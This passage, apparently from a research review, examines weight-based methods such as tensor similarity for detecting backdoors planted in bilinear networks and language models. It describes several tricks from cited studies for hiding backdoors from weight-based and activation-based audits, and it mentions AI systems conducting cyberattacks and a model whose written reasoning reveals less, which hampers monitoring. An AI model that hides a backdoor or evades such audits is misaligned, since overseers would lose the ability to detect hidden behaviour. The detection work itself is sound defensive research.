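| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 | Weights |
| Tensor similarity, slice for 9 | 0.43 | Weights and the target digit |

Comparing outputs on stamped images works best by far, but it requires knowing the trigger. Among the scores that don't need the trigger or the target, tensor similarity works best. Its lead over matrix similarity is modest, as expected for a fine-tuned copy, and the researchers call the simpler score "not a bad baseline" for this task.

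The 0.43 is harder to interpret. Choosing the slice for 9 relies on already knowing the answer, which the researchers concede would be cheating in a real audit. They suggest first computing which slice changed most, and say this would usually be the slice for 9. An auditor could calculate all ten contrasts and take the largest, but the largest of the ten is likely to look high even after harmless training, so the auditor would need to know what values harmless training usually produces.

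The slice for 4 also changed, perhaps because a 4 resembles a 9, and judging from the published numbers, other slices probably did too. The similarity of two whole networks is roughly an average of their slice similarities, weighted towards larger slices. If all ten slices were equally large, a contrast of 0.43 for the 9 and 0.24 for the whole network would imply an average of about 0.22 for the other nine. If only the slice for 9 had changed, it would have to account for more than half of the network's squared norm. Some change in other slices is expected, since a stamped image of a 3 with the label 9 teaches the network to lower its score for 3 as well as raise its score for 9. So the slice for 9 probably contains the largest part of the backdoor, but a good deal of the total change is in other slices.

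Another problem is that the five numbers include no comparison with a classifier fine-tuned for equally long on clean images. A contrast of 0.24 shows that the network changed. We would need to know how large the contrast would have been without the stamps to judge whether it also distinguishes a backdoor from an ordinary update. The control stage in the forgetting experiment is mildly reassuring, because the slice for 9 stayed in the same group when training merely continued.

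The experiment also left open the most informative question, whether the trigger can be identified from the weights. The trigger is known to be a diamond in the upper right corner, so the change should respond to that pattern. For a single bilinear layer, the eigenvectors of Δ for the score 9 can be drawn as images. If one of the leading eigenvectors showed the diamond, the method would have located the backdoor in the input as well as in the output, without using any stamped images. This test would require decomposing existing checkpoints but no further training.

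### Learning modular addition

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 is 7. The network receives two numbers, each as a list of 112 zeros and a single 1, and must output their sum modulo 113. It has one bilinear layer with 64 hidden units followed by a linear map, plus biases and normalisation. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it for 100,000 steps on 60% of the 113² = 12,769 possible inputs.

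Researchers like this task because networks often learn it in two phases. They first memorise the training examples while doing badly on the rest, and much later their validation accuracy jumps. This delayed jump is known as grokking. The solution they end up with is well understood. It represents each number as a position on a circle and relies on the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

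where w = 2πf/113 for some whole number f, the frequency. A bilinear layer suits this formula well, because each product on the right is exactly what one hidden unit computes: L looks up cos(wa), and R looks up cos(wb).

The grid of tensor similarities had three blocks, for the untrained network, the memorising network and the final solution. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tracked which frequencies the network used, and found no clear ones during memorisation. Once clear frequencies appeared, they kept shifting after validation accuracy had jumped, and tensor similarity also showed changes over this period.

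This is the only experiment with an independent account of the mechanism to check the similarity score against. The frequencies confirm that the network was still reorganising when, judging by accuracy alone, learning would have seemed over.

It is less clear how much of that late reorganisation affected the answers. Each output has 25,651 quadratic coefficients, one for every pair of input entries. Each list contains only a single 1, so two different entries from the same list are never both nonzero, and 12,656 of the coefficients, nearly half, have no effect on any valid input. These coefficients still count towards tensor similarity, and they can change during training, for instance because weight decay keeps shrinking all the weights. It would be easy to check how much this matters by running two checkpoints on all 12,769 possible inputs and comparing every answer. Because there are so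 few inputs, a data-free method also has little practical advantage on this task.

### A small language model

To test a deeper network, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a language model with two layers of bilinear attention and nothing else between its input and output maps. It has 2.9 million parameters, about 2.1 million of them in the input and output maps, which turn words into vectors and back. They trained it on about 3.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large public collection of text, which took five hours on one graphics processor. They saved 101 checkpoints, spaced more closely early in training.

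They compared tensor similarity with four other scores:

- the similarity of the activations just before the output map, on text from the Pile
- output similarity on the same text
- output similarity when the model receives random Gaussian vectors instead of text
- matrix similarity.

A rough guide to what the model was learning was how much better it predicted common short word sequences than ordinary text. This measure kept changing through most of training. Tensor similarity showed several blocks with sharp edges, while the four other scores separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

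Nobody planted a change in this model, so there is no known answer to check the blocks against. The researchers say they did not explore what the differences correspond to. More blocks could mean that tensor similarity is more sensitive to real changes in the function, or that it is reacting to something else.

Another score, output similarity on Gaussian vectors, gives a reason for doubt. It is close to the quantity that tensor similarity is supposed to represent, but it did not show the blocks. There are at least three possible explanations: the layer-by-layer calculation doesn't equal the Gaussian average in deep networks, large and similar average outputs can mask other changes in the Gaussian score, and depth can magnify a slight drift into a sharp edge. Deciding between these would require taking a checkpoint from each side of an edge and finding inputs on which the two behave differently.

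### How much two training runs differ anyway

A planted change between separately trained networks can be found only if it is larger than the ordinary variation between training runs. In the classifiers that Pearce and colleagues trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 across five runs of each size. Classifiers of similar sizes also had mostly similar top eigenvectors.

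These cosines are high, but the networks can still differ substantially. Suppose that the main term for a digit is λ(vᵀx)² in one network and λ(wᵀx)² in the other, and that the cosine between v and w is 0.9. The difference between the two terms then has a squared norm equal to 38% of that of either term. At a cosine of 0.8, it is 72%. Two equally good classifiers for the same task can therefore have a large Δ, which would hide a small planted change. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoided this problem when they moved a change from one classifier to another by first taking the difference within a single training run.

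Pearce and colleagues also changed the training recipe and looked at the effect on the eigenvectors. Adding random noise to the images during training removed the reliance on stray edge pixels, and stronger noise made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Shifting the images by up to seven pixels made the same stroke appear in several eigenvectors, each at its own position. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made almost no difference even at high rates.

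These are known changes too, and the weights reflect them in ways that make sense. But the researchers judged most of the effects by eye, from pictures of each network's eigenvectors, and did not decompose the difference between two networks. Their account of noise is also inconsistent. They write in the main text that more noise reduces the number of eigenvectors that matter, but their measurements in an appendix show that noise increases it and weight decay reduces it.

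### The missing head-to-head test

The four experiments do not show whether weights locate differences better than activations do. The only alternative methods they tested were similarity scores, which give one number for a pair of networks or, at most, one number per class. They did not test crosscoders or activation patching, the methods people use to find where two models differ. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiments tested detection more than attribution to components.

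No replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In their August survey, Tarasov and colleagues rank interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods for language models. They count three substantive works, including the one by Pearce and colleagues but not the work on tensor similarity. They don't compare the three in a table because the works analyse different objects.

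*Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026), a later paper that cites the tensor similarity work, describes a network trained to predict from the weights of two other networks how similar their activations are, as measured by CKA and related scores. The method works on ordinary architectures and, after training, doesn't require running the networks being compared. Its predictions were accurate enough to pick out matching layers in networks that weren't in its training data. But because it is trained to reproduce activation-based scores, it can't show whether those scores or the weights give the more faithful answer.

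Tests with planted changes are more common in ordinary language models. The table compares four of them. *Watch the Weights* takes the main directions of a weight difference and flags prompts whose activations line up with them.

| Study | Network | Weight-based method | Activation-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues | Bilinear classifier | Tensor similarity | None that locates a change |
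| Kumar | Ordinary, 360 million parameters | None | Crosscoder, autoencoder on differences |
| *Watch the Weights* (2025) | Ordinary language models | Main directions of the weight difference | Size of the activation difference |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Ordinary, 4 billion parameters | Main directions, translated into words | Average difference, translated into words |

No study combines a polynomial network with a serious activation-based method. However, studies of ordinary models report measurements that the SVHN backdoor experiment leaves out, such as false alarm rates. *Watch the Weights* flagged 93–100% of prompts containing a trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. The best feature that Kumar found raised no false alarms. The evidence that Kumar's backdoor worked is weak, though, because it rests on only five pieces of generated code per condition.

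The study by Petrowitsch and colleagues comes closest to the missing test, and they state that nobody had compared the weight-based and activation-based approaches before. On unmodified backdoors, simply comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well as any other method. The failures already described came from attempts to hide the backdoors. Penalizing the model during fine-tuning for behaving differently on clean prompts removed the trace that activation-based methods rely on. Reordering the hidden units defeated the weight-based methods, as did training only the layers that read from the model's main stream of activations. No method withstood both kinds of attack.

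In a bilinear network, a comparison of weight tensors should still work against all three tricks. It doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units, a change in L or R appears in Δ even if D stays fixed, and good behaviour on clean inputs doesn't remove a term that responds to the trigger. An attacker would have to do something else, such as hide the backdoor among large changes to coefficients that never matter in practice, like those of pixels that are always black. Nobody has tried either the tricks or the countermeasure on a bilinear network.

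A method can reliably detect a backdoor from a model's weights without finding the weights responsible for it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every word piece in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had changed the response of a model's early layers to it. The top candidate belonged to the real trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the behaviour did not depend on the changes to those weights. The ranking also needed calibration against harmless fine-tuning. Without it, the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the raw weight difference measured had nothing to do with a backdoor.

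Both checks would take little compute for the SVHN classifier, which has only about 230,000 weights if the images are 32 pixels square. The first would fine-tune a second copy on clean images for the same length of time, to see how large a contrast harmless training produces. The second would put the old slice for 9 back into the network with the backdoor and count how many stamped images it still classifies as a 9. A crosscoder trained on the 256 hidden units of both copies, and patching between the copies, could be tested on whether they identify the right digit and corner of the image, and on how much of the backdoor disappears when the part they identify is restored.

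## Which networks can be compared this way

Comparing whole networks by their weight tensors requires every output to be a polynomial in the inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this their method's main limitation, because it excludes most state-of-the-art architectures. Modern language models violate this requirement in several places, and the fixes differ in how much of the exact algebra they preserve.

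### What breaks the algebra

Networks compared this way can contain matrix multiplications, biases and skip connections. They can also use a causal mask, which stops each position in a text from drawing on later ones, and rotary position encoding, which rotates vectors by fixed angles, because both only multiply by fixed numbers. They can end in a softmax too, since we can compare the scores that go into it.

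The swish function inside SwiGLU does break the condition. It computes z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which near zero is approximately

z/2 + z²/4 − z⁴/48

This gives 0.729 at z = 1, where the true value is 0.731, but 0.67 at z = 4, where the true value is 3.93. Adding more terms doesn't help at z = 4, because the series diverges for z larger than π. A polynomial fitted over a wider range would do better, but only within that range, and choosing that range would require running the network on data.

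Softmax attention divides exponentials by their sum, and ordinary normalisation divides a vector by its own length, so neither is a polynomial. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative layers, or experts, at each level, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Even if the experts are bilinear, the network computes a separate polynomial for each possible route rather than a single one for all inputs. With 8 experts per layer and 2 active at a time, 12 layers allow about 2 × 10¹⁷ routes. Riggs thinks such models would still keep most of the benefits. We could compare two of them along a single route, but this wouldn't show whether fine-tuning had changed which route a token takes, as it may.

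| Component | Remedy | Is the result exactly polynomial? |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU gate | Remove the swish function | Yes |
| Softmax attention | Use bilinear attention | Yes |
| Normalisation of each vector | Divide by one fixed average | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts routing | Compare one route at a time | Only along that route |

Riggs also notes that tensor contraction works with other definitions of addition and multiplication, which could allow more of the standard nonlinear functions. But inner products and cosines depend on the ordinary definitions.

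The term "tensor network" can mislead here. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orús, 2025) discusses networks in which chains of small tensors replace the large weight matrices, mainly to save memory. These networks usually keep the original nonlinear functions between layers, so subtracting one network from another is no easier than before. The paper lists a fully tensorised network, including activation functions and normalisation, as a goal for future research.

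### Three ways to handle normalisation

Normalisation keeps the values inside a network at a manageable size during training, so leaving it out is risky for deep networks. Dooms and colleagues divide each vector by an average size instead of its own size. After training, this average is a fixed number that they multiply into the neighbouring matrix, so the finished network is exactly polynomial.

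The two-layer language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalises only once, just before the output map. It divides the vectors at all positions by a single number s, the root mean square of the vector at the first position:

s = √(mean of h₀ⱼ² + ε)

Here h₀ⱼ is the j-th entry of that vector and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the causal mask, s depends only on the first token of the text. Dividing by s never changes which next word scores highest, but it does change the probability the model assigns to that word.

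The weight tensor does not include s, so two models with identical tensors can still give different probabilities. For example, doubling one model's final vectors and halving its output map leaves the polynomial unchanged, but doubles s and halves every score. For this model, a tensor similarity of 1 therefore guarantees the same ranking of next words, but not the same probabilities.

Riggs kept RMSNorm, the usual normalisation in modern language models, which divides each vector x by its root mean square n. He calls it "secretly a tensor network" and credits the explanation to Dooms, who had not yet published it. The algebra of a bilinear layer B without biases suggests how this might work. Dividing the layer's input by n divides its output by n², so with a skip connection the result is

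x + B(x)/n² = (n²x + B(x)) / n²

Since n² is an average of squares, it is a polynomial, so the result is a ratio of two polynomials. If another RMSNorm follows, the denominator cancels, and we only need to compare the numerators.

This argument has limits. The degree can triple with each layer instead of doubling. Multiplying a numerator by a positive polynomial changes the tensor but not the normalised output, so a low similarity would again be ambiguous. Biases and bilinear attention also produce odd powers of n, which contain square roots. Riggs's models also normalise the vectors that determine the attention pattern, and he accepts that this small part of the network isn't a tensor network.

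### The cost of switching

On the house-number images, Dooms and colleagues compared stacks of bilinear layers with ReLU networks of the same depth:

| Layers | Bilinear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A linear model reaches only 23% accuracy, so bilinear layers provide nearly all of the improvement that ReLU layers do. But the bilinear networks make 13–16% more mistakes, and four bilinear layers are only about as accurate as two ReLU layers. Dooms and colleagues add that ReLU networks benefit from more passes through the same data, while bilinear networks sometimes don't. The gap may therefore be hardest to close when data is scarce.

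Pearce and colleagues compared the performance of bilinear layers and SwiGLU in six-layer language models trained on children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss (a measure of prediction error) was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's loss. After the same training time, the losses were almost equal, at 1.337 and 1.336, though Pearce and colleagues warn that more efficient code could change this.

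These models still used softmax attention, so the 6% penalty is for layers that we can compare exactly, one at a time. A network that is polynomial from end to end also needs bilinear attention.

Riggs measured the effect of both changes in January 2026. He trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, with every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear layers and softmax or bilinear attention, and recorded how many batches of data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Replacing SwiGLU made almost no difference. Replacing softmax attention slightly increased the number of batches needed, and the model with both replacements needed about 4% more.

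The 4% could be too low or too high. Bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters, which should have helped it. Riggs also treated all the models as equally fast per step, although softmax attention ran faster because its code was optimised. On the other hand, he started from a training recipe that others had tuned for softmax attention in a smaller model, and at that smaller size the bilinear variants did much worse. He estimates that bilinear attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better. Nobody has measured how the gap changes with scale. The normalisation also means that these models aren't exactly polynomial.

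Bilinear attention could have an advantage on long texts, because its computation can grow linearly with the length of the text, while softmax attention's grows quadratically. With attention heads of width 128, bilinear attention needs less arithmetic once the text is longer than 128² = 16,384 tokens. But its attention table can have a rank of at most 16,384, so the savings begin at the same length where this limit starts to restrict what the model can express.

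### Converting an existing model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so it would help if we could convert one that already exists. Pearce and colleagues tried this in *Weight-based Decomposition* with TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Its SwiGLU layers use a version of swish with an adjustable parameter β:

swish(z) = z · sigmoid(βz)

TinyLlama has β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the function is z/2 and the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues set β to 0 immediately in one run and lowered it gradually in another. After about 105 million tokens of further training, both runs had reached the same loss.

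In their later paper, Pearce and colleagues lowered β to 0 over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. As a baseline, they gave a copy of the model the same training without changing β. Compared with this copy, the converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher, which is an increase of about 5% in perplexity. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped. The conversion used a single graphics processor and about 0.01% as many tokens as the original training. The converted model still has softmax attention and ordinary normalisation, so only its bilinear layers can be compared exactly.

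Pearce and colleagues suggest converting existing models in order to analyse them. For comparing two models, this raises a problem, because each conversion adds changes of its own. Let A and B be the functions computed by the original models, and let a and b be the changes that conversion makes to them. The difference between the converted models is then

(B + b) − (A + a) = (B − A) + (b − a)

The unwanted part disappears only if a and b are the same. If the conversions were unrelated and each changed its model by 5% of its norm, b − a would be about 7% of the norm, which would hide a fine-tuning update of 1%.

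Conversion also makes the comparison depend on data again. Suppose a unit's gate is ReLU(z), where z is −1 on all ordinary text and 1 when a hidden trigger appears. The gate is then 0 on ordinary text and 1 on the trigger. A linear replacement such as c(z + 1) is also 0 on ordinary text for any c, but on the trigger it is 2c, which is correct only if c is ½. Training on ordinary text cannot determine c, so conversion could erase a backdoor, weaken it or exaggerate it. The small rise in loss does not rule this out, because it is an average over ordinary text.

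A difference between converted models is therefore a hypothesis to test on the originals. No published study seems to have compared two converted models. Such a comparison should use the same data in the same order for both conversions, to make a and b as similar as possible. Converting the base model twice, with different data, would show how large a difference conversion produces by itself. If an eigenvector of the difference between the converted models suggests a particular input, we can run both original models on it.

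### Comparing the weights of ordinary transformers

We can also subtract the weight matrices of an ordinary model and its fine-tuned copy directly. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan do this for two matrices in every layer, the ones through which the attention and feed-forward parts write their results. If both models feed the same activation vector a into such a matrix, their outputs differ by exactly

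ΔW · a, where ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

A singular value decomposition of ΔW then ranks the output directions by how strongly fine-tuning changed them.

Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions for each matrix. While the tuned model runs, they record the lowest and highest cosine between its activations and each direction, and flag any prompt that produces a cosine outside the range seen so far. They can also remove the flagged direction from the activations to steer the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

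The false alarm rate has a proven upper bound. If harmless prompts arrive in random order, the n-th has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after about 256,000 prompts.

The method has no comparable guarantee of noticing a hidden behaviour. It detected nearly all the backdoors, but its detection rate ranged from 36% to 95% for three models trained to "forget" certain topics. In one model with a backdoor, a direction that clearly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it ranked only twelfth among the directions for its matrix, so an auditor who looked at just the first few would have missed it.

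The formula for ΔW · a is also exact for only one matrix at a time. Once an earlier layer has changed, later layers receive a different a in each model, and the effect of the earlier change depends on the nonlinear functions in between. The difference tensor of a bilinear network includes those effects.

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of simpler components, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. The components can add up exactly to the weights, but their separate outputs don't add up to the network's output, because the network is not linear in its weights. Finding out which components matter for which inputs also requires running the network on data.

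Data-free estimates are possible for some networks that aren't polynomial. Consider two ReLU units, ReLU(wᵀx) and ReLU(vᵀx), with independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1. If θ is the angle between w and v, the average product of the two units is

‖w‖ ‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

The outputs of a network with one hidden layer are weighted sums of such units, so adding up this expression over all pairs of units gives the exact average product of two networks' outputs. For example, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) have a cosine of 1/π, or about 0.32. This average product is the ReLU counterpart of the Gaussian metric, and like that metric it doesn't depend on the order of the units. It also gives the exact average squared difference for each output, but not a finite list of coefficients that we could decompose into input patterns.

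The calculation is no longer exact for deeper networks, because the inputs to the second layer are not Gaussian. A common approximation treats them as Gaussian and tracks only their means and covariances, but it can be badly wrong for rare events such as a hidden trigger. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a unit in the second layer switches on when their sum, |x|, exceeds 3. This happens for 0.27% of inputs, but the approximation gives 0.013%, about a twentieth of the true figure.

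### Does the restriction matter?

Riggs thinks researchers who study models below a billion parameters should use polynomial ones. He thinks anyone who cannot explain how even one of these models solves a task is probably confused about something fundamental. He also argues that bilinear layers resemble the layers of current large models more closely than ReLU layers do. In a ReLU layer, a change in the input can change the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers have no such limit, because they multiply two functions of the input. Results from ReLU models may therefore not carry over to SwiGLU models.

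He doesn't expect frontier developers to adopt polynomial models if they are much less efficient, say by 50%. But he sees a use for smaller ones that do a single task where failure could do serious harm, such as driving, and for models of biology whose workings scientists want to learn from. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue more modestly that polynomial networks are complex enough to be worthwhile test beds for interpretability, even if nobody deploys them.

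The opposing case starts from the models already in use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models' written reasoning reveals less of their thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitoring activations directly more urgent. Another reason is the growing number of real incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computers.

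Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

This argument is hard to answer in an incident investigation, because the model that misbehaved already exists and converting it could change the behaviour being studied.

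Some recent evidence also weakens the case for a special architecture. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an ordinary language model, have one main job if we count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The blogger thezvi, who discusses this work in *I Can See Everything*, considers the result important but doesn't think it means that interpretability is nearly solved. If the estimate holds up, it would be easier to describe in words which units fine-tuning changed, but we still wouldn't know how those changes affect the output on untested inputs.

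The two research programmes could help each other. Activation-based methods are hard to check on deployed models because the right answer is rarely known. It is known for a small bilinear classifier with a planted backdoor, so such a classifier suits the crosscoder test suggested earlier. Error rates measured on it might not carry over to a large transformer, but if a method failed on the small network, investigators would need a good explanation for the failure before relying on the method.
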